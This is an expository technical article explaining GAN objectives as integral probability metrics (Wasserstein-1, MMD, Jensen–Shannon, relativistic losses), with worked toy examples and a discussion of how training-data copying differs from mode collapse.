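# Generative adversarial networks as minimisers of integral probability metrics, and why that does not guarantee new samples

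## The two networks, the training data and the distance between distributions

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that learns from a set of examples, usually images, to produce more samples of the same kind. One network, the generator, makes samples out of random numbers. The other, the critic (many papers call it the "discriminator"), gives each sample a score, and training uses the scores to improve the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the critic to the police, with each side forcing the other to improve until the forged notes pass for genuine ones.

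The comparison does not rule out copying. A forger with a good enough photocopier can also make notes that pass, and a generator that reproduced its training images would do very well against a critic. It would be useless to someone who wanted new images, and could do harm if the training images were patients' scans. Whether GAN training prevents copying depends on what it minimises, which for many GANs is a distance between two probability distributions.

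### How the networks train

Once training ends, the generator $G$ is a fixed function, so all the variety in its output comes from its input. This input is a latent vector $z$, a list of random numbers drawn from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. Each $z$ gives one sample $G(z)$, and different $z$ give different samples unless $G$ maps them to the same point.

The smallest possible case is worth having in mind. Let a sample be a single number between 0 and 1, and let $z$ be uniform on $[0,1]$. The generator $G(z)=z$ then produces numbers spread evenly over the interval, and the generator $G(z)=1/2$ produces one number for ever. A generator shaped like a staircase, with four equally wide steps at heights 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, produces only those four numbers, each a quarter of the time. (A network with continuous activation functions cannot make a perfect step, but it can make a ramp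 as steep as one likes.)

None of these generators has a formula for the probability of each output, which Goodfellow and colleagues listed among the method's disadvantages. A user can draw as many samples as they like from a trained GAN but cannot look up the probability of a particular face.

The critic $f$ takes a sample and returns a single number. In the 2014 design that number was the probability that the sample was real, and the loss used its logarithm. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, dropped the logarithm and let the score be any real number, which makes the procedure easier to follow:

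1. Draw $m$ latent vectors and run them through the generator. Draw $m$ training examples $x_1,\dots,x_m$.
2. Change the critic's weights a little, so as to raise the gap in average score, $\frac1m\sum_i f(x_i)-\frac1m\sum_i f(G(z_i))$.
3. Do steps 1 and 2 $k$ times.
4. Draw $m$ fresh latent vectors and, leaving the critic alone, change the generator's weights a little, so as to raise $\frac1m\sum_i f(G(z_i))$.
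5. Go back to step 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues used $k=1$, the cheapest choice. Arjovsky and colleagues used five critic steps for each generator step, with batches of 64.

Training alternates between the two networks because training the critic to its optimum before every generator step takes too much computation, and Goodfellow and colleagues warned that on a finite dataset it would also overfit. Too many generator steps in a row, however, can make the generator's outputs collapse. For example, if the critic stays fixed at $f(x)=x$ on the interval $[0,1]$, the generator's best response is to output 1 for every $z$. In general, as Arjovsky and colleagues explain, the best generator against a fixed critic puts all its outputs on the points with the highest scores. Goodfellow and colleagues called this collapse "the Helvetica scenario", and the usual remedy is to keep the critic up to date.

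Step 4 uses no training examples. Whatever the generator's weights come to encode about the data arrives through the critic's scores.

### Three distributions, one of them out of reach

The training examples are samples from an unknown target distribution $P^*$. For a GAN that generates portraits, $P^*$ would be something like the distribution of face photographs that a particular camera might have taken in particular places. The training distribution $P_n$, also called the empirical distribution, puts probability $1/n$ on each of the $n$ training examples and zero on everything else. The model distribution $P_G$ is the distribution of the generator's outputs.

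In the running example, $P^*$ is the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$. The training set has four points, 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8, so $P_n$ gives each of them probability 1/4. Four random draws would rarely be so evenly spaced, but the even spacing keeps the sums short. The generator $G(z)=z$ is perfect because $P_G=P^*$. The staircase generator has $P_G=P_n$.

Training uses $P_n$ and never $P^*$. The 2014 algorithm asks for batches from the "data generating distribution", which is a convenient fiction, because in practice the batches come from the same $n$ files over and over. Liang (2018), in *How Well Generative Adversarial Networks Learn Distributions*, sets the two problems side by side. Writing $\mathbb E_P[f]$ for the average score that a critic $f$ gives to samples from $P$, the problem one would like to solve is

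$$\min_G\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \big(\mathbb E_{P^*}[f]-\mathbb E_{P_G}[f]\big),$$

and the problem one can actually pose is

$$\min_G\ \sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \big(\mathbb E_{P_n}[f]-\mathbb E_{P_G}[f]\big).$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the critic class, the set of functions allowed as critics, and "sup" means the largest value over that class, or the smallest upper bound if no critic attains one.

Training also estimates the generator's side of the gap, $\mathbb E_{P_G}[f]$, from samples. The review by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* makes this explicit by replacing the expectation with an average over finitely many latent vectors. The resulting error matters much less than the distance between $P_n$ and $P^*$, because the person training the GAN can make it as small as they like by drawing more latent vectors, which takes little computation. Reducing the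 distance between $P_n$ and $P^*$ requires collecting more data.

### The largest gap that a critic can find

Both problems contain the same inner quantity. For any two distributions $P$ and $Q$, define

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\big(\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]\big).$$

This is an integral probability metric (IPM), the largest difference in average score that any critic in $\mathcal F$ can produce between the two distributions. Müller (1997) proposed the name in *Integral Probability Metrics and Their Generating Classes of Functions* as a more intuitive label for what the probabilist Zolotarev had called metrics with a "ζ-structure". The connection to GANs is now standard. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2020) write in *Statistical Guarantees of Generative Adversarial Networks for Distribution Estimation* that GANs "essentially minimize an IPM". Different choices of $\mathcal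 F$ give different GANs, including those that minimise the Wasserstein-1 distance and the maximum mean discrepancy.

Müller's formula takes the absolute value of the difference, and the GAN version above leaves it out. The two agree when $\mathcal F$ is closed under sign change, meaning that it contains $-f$ whenever it contains $f$. If a critic $f$ gives a negative difference, then $-f$ gives a positive difference of the same size. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues state this equality in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (2009).

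Without that closure, the formula can give a negative value that depends on the order of the distributions. Let $\mathcal F$ contain the single function $f(x)=x$, let $P$ be a distribution that always gives 0, and let $Q$ always give 1. The "distance" from $P$ to $Q$ is then $-1$, and from $Q$ to $P$ it is $+1$. Adding $-f$ to the class makes both distances 1. Assuming closure loses no generality, since Müller proved that adding sign flips, or functions shifted by a constant, to the class leaves the absolute-value distance unchanged. Shifts have no effect because adding 100 to every score a critic gives raises both averages by 100 and leaves their difference the same.

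An IPM has most of the properties of an ordinary distance. The distance from $P$ to itself is 0. The order of $P$ and $Q$ does not matter. And going by way of a third distribution $R$ is never shorter, because for every single critic

$$\big|\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]\big|\ \le\ \big|\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_R[f]\big|+\big|\mathbb E_R[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]\big|,$$

and the inequality survives taking the largest value on each side.

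Two different distributions can also be at distance 0. For example, if $\mathcal F$ contains only the function that scores everything 0, all distributions are at distance 0 from one another. Mathematicians call a distance that allows this a pseudometric (Müller says "semimetric"). The distance is a metric exactly when, for every pair of different distributions, $\mathcal F$ contains a critic whose averages on the two differ.

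### Three critic classes on the running example

One way to limit a critic is to limit how fast its score can change. A function $f$ is 1-Lipschitz if

$$|f(x)-f(y)|\le \|x-y\|\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } y,$$

where $\|x-y\|$ is the distance between the two samples, for instance the Euclidean distance between two images as lists of pixel values. It is $K$-Lipschitz if the right-hand side reads $K\|x-y\|$ instead. On the real line this is a limit on steepness: the graph of a 1-Lipschitz function never rises or falls faster than a 45-degree line. For images it means that two nearly identical pictures must get nearly identical scores. Allowing slope $K$ instead of slope 1 multiplies the distance by $K$.

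Now compare $P^*$, uniform on $[0,1]$, with the four-point distribution $P_n$. The answer depends heavily on the critic class.

| Critic class $\mathcal F$ | A best critic | Average on $P^*$ | Average on $P_n$ | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear functions with slope at most 1 | any of them, for example $f(x)=x$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1-Lipschitz functions | $f(x)$ = distance from $x$ to the nearest training point | 1/16 | 0 | 1/16 |
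| All functions with values in $[0,1]$ | $f(x)=0$ at the four training points, 1 elsewhere | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For a linear critic $f(x)=ax+b$, the average score is $a$ times the average sample, plus $b$. Both distributions have average 1/2, so every linear critic gives a gap of 0.

*1-Lipschitz critics.* The best critic is a zigzag that is 0 at each training point and rises with slope 1 to a height of 1/8 halfway between neighbours and at the two ends of the interval. It averages 1/16 over $[0,1]$ and 0 over the training points. No 1-Lipschitz critic $f$ can do better. Each quarter of the interval has one training point $x_i$ at its centre, and $f(x)-f(x_i)\le|x-x_i|$ for any $x$ in that quarter. The right-hand side averages 1/16 over the quarter, so averaging over the four quarters gives $\mathbb E_{P^*}[f]-\mathbb E_{P_n}[f]\le 1/16$.

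Arjovsky and colleagues also describe the Wasserstein-1 distance as the least work, measured as mass times distance, needed to move probability, as if it were earth, from one distribution's shape into the other's. Here the plan that takes the least work moves the mass in each quarter to the training point at its centre, an average distance of 1/16. A classical theorem, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, shows that this minimum always equals the value given by the best critic.

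*All functions with values in $[0,1]$* give the total variation distance. Four single points have zero length, so a draw from $P^*$ hits one of them with probability 0. A critic that equals 1 at those points and 0 elsewhere therefore gives the largest possible distance, 1. This class is not closed under sign change, since $-f$ can be negative, but it contains $1-f$ whenever it contains $f$, and replacing $f$ with $1-f$ reverses the sign of the difference in means. Müller, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues, among others, scale the distance so that its maximum is 2.

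The last two classes are related, as a class that combines their constraints shows. Suppose critics must have values in $[0,1]$ *and* slope at most $K$. Up to $K=8$, the best critic is the zigzag with slope $K$, turned upside down so that it peaks at the training points, and the distance is $K/16$. Beyond $K=8$, the best critic is four separate spikes of height 1 that narrow as $K$ grows, and the distance is $1-4/K$. The distance is therefore 1/2 at $K=8$ and 0.95 at $K=80$. The steeper the critics can be, the more the distance depends on the particular positions of the four training points. As $K$ grows without bound, the distance between any finite training set and the smooth distribution it came from approaches 1, the largest possible value.

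### When zero distance means equal distributions

Linear critics give distance 0 between two clearly different distributions. They do the same for worse mismatches. A generator stuck at $G(z)=1/2$ has average 1/2, as do $P^*$ and $P_n$, so its distance from both is 0.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, worked out which classes avoid this. They observed that if two distributions have the same average for $f$ and the same average for $g$, they have the same average for every weighted sum of $f$ and $g$, so even a small class can be enough. They proved that, for a class of bounded continuous critics, zero distance implies equal distributions if weighted sums of the critics, plus a constant, can approximate every bounded continuous function to any accuracy over the whole space at once. On a compact space such as $[0,1]$, this condition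 is also necessary. Linear critics fail because their weighted sums are also straight lines, which cannot approximate a hump.

The theorem applies even to a very small class, such as critics made of a single ReLU neuron. These have the form $f(x)=\max(0,wx+b)$, which is flat on one side of a kink and sloped on the other. Weighted sums of such functions can approximate any continuous curve, so a zero distance over this class means that the two distributions are equal.

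A distance that separates all distributions in principle may still be tiny between very different ones. In the running example, with slopes of at most 1, the best single-neuron critic has its kink at a training point, for instance $f(x)=\max(0,x-7/8)$. That critic averages 1/128 on $P^*$ and 0 on $P_n$, so the distance is 1/128, an eighth of the 1/16 that the best 1-Lipschitz critic reaches. Zhang and colleagues make this point in general terms, and note that a larger class of critics never gives a smaller distance.

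### Copying and mode collapse

Two faults can spoil a generator, and people often run them together.

An exact copy is an output identical to a training example. A near copy is an output so close to a training example that it amounts to the same thing, but it is difficult to say how close that is. Majhi and Bagchi (2026), in *The Null Is the Hard Part*, count an image as a copy if its distance from a training image is at most a quarter of the typical distance between neighbouring real images, so the threshold adapts to the data. In the running example, neighbours are 1/4 apart, so the threshold is 1/16.

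A generator can fail to produce new samples without making exact copies of its training data. If it picks a training point at random and adds noise of at most 1/64 either way, its outputs will practically never match a training point exactly, but they will all be near copies.

Near copies alone do not show that a generator is copying. The intervals within 1/16 of the four training points cover half of $[0,1]$, so half of all fresh draws from $P^*$ are near copies too. (With training points on the same sort of grid in ten dimensions, the share falls below one in a thousand.) A generator therefore *copies* if it produces training examples, or near duplicates of them, more often than they occur among fresh draws from $P^*$. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) makes this comparison separately around each training point, and counts a point as copied if the generator places much more probability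 near it than $P^*$ does.

*A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta, 2020) used a looser criterion, under which a generator copies if, in some region of the space, its outputs lie systematically closer to the training set than fresh draws from the data distribution do. Majhi and Bagchi object that a generator can meet this criterion without reproducing any training image. The objection seems right, at least if the concern is reproduction.

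Mode collapse means that a generator's outputs have too little variety, whether or not they resemble training examples. The generator stuck at 1/2 is an extreme case. Its only output is 1/8 away from the nearest training point, twice the near-copy threshold, so it does not copy. Meehan and colleagues give a less extreme example. If $P^*$ is an equal mixture of two Gaussians and the generator models one of them perfectly, it misses half of the distribution but does not copy any training examples.

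The staircase generator has the opposite fault. Every output is an exact copy, but each quarter of the interval gets its proper share of the samples. Meehan and colleagues describe a generator that outputs random picks from the training set, so it copies everything without over-representing any region. Such copying can also happen in practice. Majhi and Bagchi trained a small diffusion model, which unlike a GAN turns noise into an image step by step, on 100 images. Of 500 samples, 483 were copies, and together they reproduced 96 of the 100 images. The small GANs and autoencoders in the same experiments, trained on 50 to 50,000 images, made no copies.

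A generator that only copies its training images can look varied if the training set is large. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) proposed measuring variety with the birthday paradox. If a generator has $N$ equally likely outputs, a batch of about $\sqrt N$ samples has a good chance of containing a duplicate, so duplicates in small batches suggest that the generator has few distinct outputs. A generator that only repeats 50,000 training images needs a batch of about 260 before a duplicate becomes more likely than not, so a page of 50 samples will usually show 50 different pictures. A duplicate indicates low variety but doesn't show whether the repeated image was in the training set.

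A generator can have both faults, as $G(z)=1/8$ does, but they have very different effects on the distance that training minimises. With 1-Lipschitz critics, the distance to $P_n$ is 1/4 for the generator stuck at 1/2, 1/16 for the perfect generator $G(z)=z$, and 0 for the staircase, which copies everything.

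## Writing a GAN objective as a distance over a class of critics

Papers on GANs usually state one loss function for each network and leave the reader to work out what distance the pair amounts to. We can find this distance by holding the generator fixed, finding the best critic in its class, and substituting that critic into the loss. The result depends only on the data distribution and the generator's distribution, and the generator is trained to make it small.

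After maximising over the critic, the GAN objective is an integral probability metric (IPM) if the loss is the critic's average score on the data minus its average score on the generated samples, with no transformation of the scores, and the class of critics does not depend on either distribution. The original 2014 loss does not meet these conditions, and neither do several later ones.

Two pairs of coins can be used to show that a quantity is not an IPM. In the first pair, one coin always lands heads and the other is fair. In the second, the coins land heads with probability 3/4 and 1/4. In both pairs, one coin's probability of heads is 1/2 higher than the other's, so the expected values of a critic $f$ under the two coins differ by $\frac12\big(f(\text{heads})-f(\text{tails})\big)$. Every IPM, whatever its class of critics, therefore gives the same distance for both pairs, and any quantity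 that gives them different values is not an IPM.

### The 2014 loss and the Jensen–Shannon divergence

The 2014 critic outputs a probability $D(x)$ that the sample $x$ is real. With $P$ for the data and $Q$ for the generator's outputs, training the critic raises

$$V=\mathbb E_P[\log D(x)]+\mathbb E_Q[\log(1-D(x))].$$

Suppose that $P$ and $Q$ have densities $p$ and $q$, and that the critic may be any function with values between 0 and 1. It can then choose its output at each point separately. A point $x$ contributes $p(x)\log D(x)+q(x)\log(1-D(x))$, and setting the derivative to zero gives the best critic that Goodfellow and colleagues found:

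$$D^*(x)=\frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

If real and generated samples arrive in equal numbers, this is the probability that a sample found at $x$ is real.

Now put $D^*$ back. Let $M$ be the equal mixture of the two distributions, with density $m=(p+q)/2$. Then $D^*=\frac12\,p/m$ and $1-D^*=\frac12\,q/m$. The two factors of $\frac12$ contribute $2\log\frac12=-\log 4$, and what is left is

$$V_{\max}=-\log 4+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)=-\log 4+2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,Q).$$

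The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a distribution with density $p$ from one with density $q$ is the average of $\log(p/q)$ under $p$. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is the mean of the KL divergences of $p$ and $q$ from their equal mixture, $(p+q)/2$. It is 0 when the distributions are equal and $\log 2\approx 0.693$ when they do not overlap.

The coins show that JS is not an IPM, since it is 0.216 for the lopsided pair and 0.131 for the mirrored pair. *Variational Principles and Machine Learning* (Makridakis, 2026) also distinguishes the original GANs from those that minimise an IPM, and *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) notes that the KL divergence is not an IPM either.

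In practice $P$ is the training distribution $P_n$, which has four points in the running example. The perfect generator $G(z)=z$ has probability 0 of hitting any of them exactly, so the best critic outputs 1 on the four points and 0 everywhere else, and JS is $\log 2$. A generator that spreads its outputs over the first tenth of the interval gets the same value. With no limit on the critic, the 2014 loss is lower only for generators that copy training points exactly with positive probability. The staircase generator, which outputs only training points, gets 0. Real critics are networks that cannot isolate single points so sharply, so the loss in use is less extreme.

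Users of the 2014 design also rarely train the generator on $V$. Write the critic's output as $D=\sigma(f)$, where $f$ is a raw score and $\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The slope of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $f$ is $-D$, so if the critic gives a poor sample a probability of 0.001 of being real, the generator gets almost no signal for improving it. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested that the generator should maximise $\log D$ instead, whose slope in the same case is 0.999. They note that this change keeps the same fixed point. Away from that point, however, the generator no longer descends the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the derivation above describes where this training can settle better than how it gets there.

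### f-GANs, moment matching and the measuring function

The Jensen–Shannon divergence belongs to the family of f-divergences. Each member comes from a convex function, which gives the family its name and which is written $h$ here because $f$ already stands for the critic. With $h(1)=0$, the divergence is $\mathbb E_Q[h(p/q)]$. An f-GAN, a design due to Nowozin and colleagues in 2016, turns this into a game between two networks by means of the convex conjugate, $h^*(s)=\sup_t\,(st-h(t))$. The definition implies that $h(t)\ge st-h^*(s)$ for every $s$, with equality at the best $s$. Setting $t=p/q$, letting $s$ be the critic's score at each point and averaging over $Q$ gives

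$$\mathbb E_Q\big[h(p/q)\big]=\sup_f\Big(\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[h^*(f)]\Big).$$

This is almost the gap in average scores, except that $h^*$ transforms the scores of the generated samples. Birmpa and Hall (2026) explain in *Graph-Informed Adversarial Modeling* how one choice of $h$ gives the 2014 loss. If $h^*(s)=-\log(2-e^s)$ and the score is $f=\log 2D$, the right-hand side becomes $V+\log 4$.

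Taking $t=1$ in the definition of $h^*$ shows that $h^*(s)\ge s$. Applying $h^*$ to the critic's output can therefore only raise the term that the loss subtracts, so over any given class of critics an f-GAN's objective is never larger than the IPM over that class. Birmpa and Hall study f-GAN objectives restricted to a class of critics $\Gamma$, known as $(f,\Gamma)$-divergences. The $(f,\Gamma)$-divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is the smallest possible sum, over all intermediate distributions $R$, of the IPM between $P$ and $R$ and the f-divergence from $R$ to $Q$.

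An IPM is zero exactly when every critic in the class has the same average on both distributions, a condition known as moment matching. Zhang and colleagues showed that moment matching also minimises an f-GAN's objective, but that the objective can reach its minimum while some of the averages differ. For an f-GAN, these are the averages of the critics' raw scores, before the output function maps them into the permitted range.

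For the 2014 loss a short calculation explains why. Let the critic use a faint copy of some raw score, $D=\sigma(\varepsilon f)$ with $\varepsilon$ small. Then

$$V+\log 4\approx\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\big(\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]\big).$$

If any raw score has different averages on the two distributions, a scaled-down copy of it, or of its negative, raises $V$ above $-\log 4$. A network can always produce this copy by shrinking the weights of its last layer. If every raw score has equal averages, $V$ cannot exceed $-\log 4$ because $\log\sigma$ is concave. The 2014 loss and the IPM over the raw scores therefore reach their minimum at the same generators. At other generators, the two losses differ in value and in the direction of their gradients.

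Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, put the two kinds of loss into one formula. They replace the logarithm with any concave function $\varphi$, the measuring function, and define

$$d_{\mathcal F,\varphi}(P,Q)=\sup_{D\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb E_P[\varphi(D)]+\mathbb E_Q[\varphi(1-D)]\Big)-2\varphi(1/2),$$

where the critics have values between 0 and 1 and the class contains $1-D$ whenever it contains $D$. Concavity ensures that when the distributions are equal the critic can do no better than to output 1/2 everywhere, and subtracting $2\varphi(1/2)$ makes the value there zero. With $\varphi=\log$ and no other limit on the critic, the formula gives twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With $\varphi(t)=t$ it becomes $\mathbb E_P[D]+1-\mathbb E_Q[D]-1$, which is the plain difference in average scores, so the distance is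 an IPM. Practical code often uses something in between, $\varphi(t)=\log(\delta+(1-\delta)t)$ for a small $\delta$, so that one confident mistake cannot send the loss to minus infinity.

Arora and colleagues list the Wasserstein-1 distance (W1) as the case of $\varphi(t)=t$ with 1-Lipschitz critics. Because their critics also take values between 0 and 1, the resulting distance equals W1 only where no two samples are more than 1 apart, as in the running example. Images can be much further apart, and the limited range then makes the distance smaller than W1.

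### Scoring real and generated samples in pairs

In the 2014 loss the critic judges each sample alone. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, argued that this omits something. Half of every batch is fake, so if the fakes begin to look more real, the critic ought to become less sure about the real images too. The relativistic loss builds this in by scoring pairs. Draw a real sample $x$ and a generated sample $y$, and train the critic to lower

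$$-\,\mathbb E_{x\sim P,\;y\sim Q}\big[\log\sigma\big(f(x)-f(y)\big)\big].$$

The quantity $\sigma(f(x)-f(y))$ estimates the probability that the real sample $x$ is more realistic than the generated sample $y$. The generator trains on the same loss with $x$ and $y$ swapped, so its gradient depends directly on real images.

If the loss averaged $f(x)-f(y)$, the expectation would split into $\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]$, and the result would be an IPM. Jolicoeur-Martineau notes that GANs built on IPMs are the special case with the identity function. Because $\log\sigma$ is curved, the average over pairs does not split. After adding $\log 2$, so that equal distributions get zero, the best critic reaches 0.347 on the lopsided pair of coins and 0.230 on the mirrored one. In the lopsided pair the real coin never shows tails, so the critic can make $f(\text{heads})-f(\text{tails})$ arbitrarily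 large without penalty. In the mirrored pair, the real coin shows tails and the fake coin heads in one toss out of sixteen on average, and the loss on those tosses keeps the best difference finite.

In the paper's 2018 experiments, a variant that compares each image with the average of the opposite kind (real or generated) trained stably enough to produce plausible 256×256 images from 2,011 training examples, which the standard loss could not do. The new loss is not an IPM, so being one cannot explain the improvement.

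### From moving mass to the Wasserstein GAN loss

Arjovsky and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, choosing the distance before the loss. Their starting point is the least-work form of the Wasserstein-1 distance,

$$W_1(P,Q)=\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb E_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

Here $\gamma$ is a transport plan, a joint distribution of pairs $(x,y)$ in which $x$ follows $P$ and $y$ follows $Q$. This form of the distance is of little use for training because it requires a search over all plans. The Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality replaces that search with one over critics.

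Half of the theorem takes a line. For any plan $\gamma$ and any 1-Lipschitz critic $f$,

$$\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]=\mathbb E_\gamma[f(x)-f(y)]\le\mathbb E_\gamma\|x-y\|,$$

so no critic can exceed the cost of any plan. The harder half is that the best critic and the cheapest plan meet. Finding the cheapest plan is a linear programme, and its dual is a pricing problem. Choose a collection price $u(x)$ and a delivery price $v(y)$, with $u(x)+v(y)\le\|x-y\|$ for every pair, and make $\mathbb E_P[u]+\mathbb E_Q[v]$ as large as possible. Duality says that this maximum equals the least cost.

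One function can do the work of both prices. Let $f(x)=\inf_y\big(\|x-y\|-v(y)\big)$. It is 1-Lipschitz, because each function in the infimum is. The constraint on the prices gives $u\le f$, and taking $y=x$ gives $f\le -v$, that is, $v\le -f$. Hence $\mathbb E_P[u]+\mathbb E_Q[v]\le\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]$, and

$$W_1(P,Q)=\sup_{f\ \text{1-Lipschitz}}\big(\mathbb E_P[f]-\mathbb E_Q[f]\big).$$

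Putting a network in place of $f$, and batch averages in place of the expectations, gives the critic's step in the training procedure described earlier. For the generator, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that if $f$ is a best critic and $\theta$ stands for the generator's weights, then

$$\nabla_\theta W_1=-\mathbb E_z\big[\nabla_\theta f(G_\theta(z))\big]$$

wherever both sides exist. This justifies the generator's step, which leaves the critic alone and climbs its score.

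The argument requires a critic network that stays Lipschitz and can represent a best critic. Arjovsky and colleagues enforced the first condition by clipping the network's weights to a small interval, and called the second "a pretty strong assumption". If the weights allow slopes up to an unknown $K$, the critic's value approximates $K\cdot W_1$ at best. The loss values of two runs with different critics are therefore not comparable, though the values within one run may be.

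### Two parallel lines

An example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how the choice of distance affects training. The data are points $(0,Z)$ in the plane, with $Z$ uniform on $[0,1]$, so they form a vertical segment. The generator has a single weight $\theta$ and produces $(\theta,Z)$, the same segment shifted sideways by $\theta$. Training should bring $\theta$ to 0.

Moving every point of one segment horizontally onto the other takes an average distance of $|\theta|$, so $W_1\le|\theta|$. The horizontal coordinate, with the appropriate sign, is a 1-Lipschitz critic whose mean on one segment exceeds its mean on the other by $|\theta|$, so $W_1=|\theta|$. The segments are disjoint unless $\theta=0$, so a critic can output 1 on one and 0 on the other, and the JS divergence is $\log 2$ however close they are.

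| Quantity | An IPM? | Value when $\theta\ne 0$ | Slope in $\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | no | infinite | none |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | no | $\log 2$ | 0 |
| Total variation | yes, over critics with values in $[0,1]$ | 1 | 0 |
| Wasserstein-1 | yes, over 1-Lipschitz critics | $\lvert\theta\rvert$ | $+1$ or $-1$ |

Gradient descent on W1 moves $\theta$ steadily towards 0, but on JS it would leave $\theta$ where it started. The same problem can arise with images. A generator that turns a latent vector of a few hundred numbers into an image of many thousands covers only a thin sheet in the space of images, and real photographs probably lie near another thin sheet that may hardly meet it. Arjovsky and colleagues also proved two general results that do not hold for JS: W1 varies continuously with the generator's weights if the generator's output does, and for the usual networks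 W1 has a gradient at almost every setting of the weights.

The example also shows why a loss curve that tracked JS would stay at $\log 2$ while the images improved, then drop only at the very end, if ever. In their 2017 experiments on 64×64 pictures of bedrooms, Arjovsky and colleagues reported that the Wasserstein loss fell as the images got better, so practitioners could use it to monitor training. They also trained both kinds of critic to the optimum on two Gaussians. The original 2014 GAN critic saturated and gave almost no gradient, while the Wasserstein critic became nearly linear.

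The useful slope comes from limiting how steep the critic may be, not from the IPM form itself. Total variation is also an IPM, and in the table it is as flat as JS. According to Zhang and colleagues, energy-based GANs, whose critics have values between 0 and a constant $M$, minimise a total variation distance, so they have the same problem in this example. Limiting the steepness of an f-GAN's critic helps too. By the inequality given earlier, its objective is then at most $|\theta|$, so it shrinks with the gap. Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that Lipschitz limits improved GANs trained with the 2014 loss in practice, and that a large comparison from 2017 found no consistent advantage for the newer losses. The parallel lines are therefore a good argument for smooth critics, but a weaker one for any particular formula.

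### Maximum mean discrepancy

For one family of critic classes, the best critic has a formula, so training a critic is optional. Each class is built from a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that measures how similar two samples are, such as the Gaussian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$. The functions $k(x,\cdot)$, one for each point $x$, generate a space of functions called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Its inner product satisfies $\langle k(x,\cdot),k(y,\cdot)\rangle=k(x,y)$, and every $f$ in the space satisfies $f(x)=\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle$. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is the IPM over the unit ball of this space, the set of all $f$ with norm at most 1.

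Averaging $f(x)=\langle f,k(x,\cdot)\rangle$ over $P$ gives $\mathbb E_P[f]=\langle f,\mu_P\rangle$, where $\mu_P=\mathbb E_P[k(X,\cdot)]$ is the mean embedding of $P$. The gap that $f$ finds is therefore $\langle f,\mu_P-\mu_Q\rangle$. Among functions of norm 1 this is largest when $f$ points in the direction of $\mu_P-\mu_Q$, and then it equals $\|\mu_P-\mu_Q\|$. Squaring and expanding,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb E[k(X,X')]+\mathbb E[k(Y,Y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(X,Y)],$$

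where $X,X'$ are independent draws from $P$ and $Y,Y'$ from $Q$. The best critic scores a point by its average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the generated samples.

The expression needs only similarities between pairs, so samples are enough to estimate it. From $m$ real samples $x_i$ and $m$ generated samples $y_j$, Bińkowski and colleagues use

$$\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}k(y_i,y_j)-\frac{2}{m^2}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j).$$

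The first two sums omit the pairs with $i=j$ because a sample is always perfectly similar to itself, so counting those pairs would make the distributions look further apart than they are. Without them the estimate is right on average, and when the distributions are equal it is negative about as often as positive.

With a kernel built from $|x-y|$, the squared MMD in the running example can be computed by hand, without a critic. Bińkowski and colleagues recall that with this kernel the squared MMD is the energy distance, $\mathbb E|X-Y|-\frac12\mathbb E|X-X'|-\frac12\mathbb E|Y-Y'|$. Between the perfect generator and $P_n$ it is $21/64-1/6-5/32=1/192$. Between the generator stuck at 1/2 and $P_n$ it is $1/4-0-5/32=3/32$. For the staircase it is 0. The three generators are in the same order as under W1.

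The unbiased estimate does not protect against copying, even though it estimates the distance to $P^*$ and not the distance to $P_n$. The pairs of training examples it omits belong to a term that does not involve the generator, so omitting them does not change the generator's gradient.

Two groups, Li and colleagues and Dziugaite and colleagues, proposed training generators in this way in 2015, and their models are called moment matching networks. They used a fixed kernel, either on pixels or on the compressed codes that an autoencoder assigns to images. Bińkowski and colleagues explain that this struggled with complex photographs because distances between pixels mean little there and a generator can learn to exploit a fixed representation. The Gaussian kernel and its slope also fall off exponentially with distance, so a sample far from the data gets almost no gradient. Bińkowski and colleagues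 preferred the rational quadratic kernel, which falls off much more slowly. Both kernels are characteristic, so the MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal.

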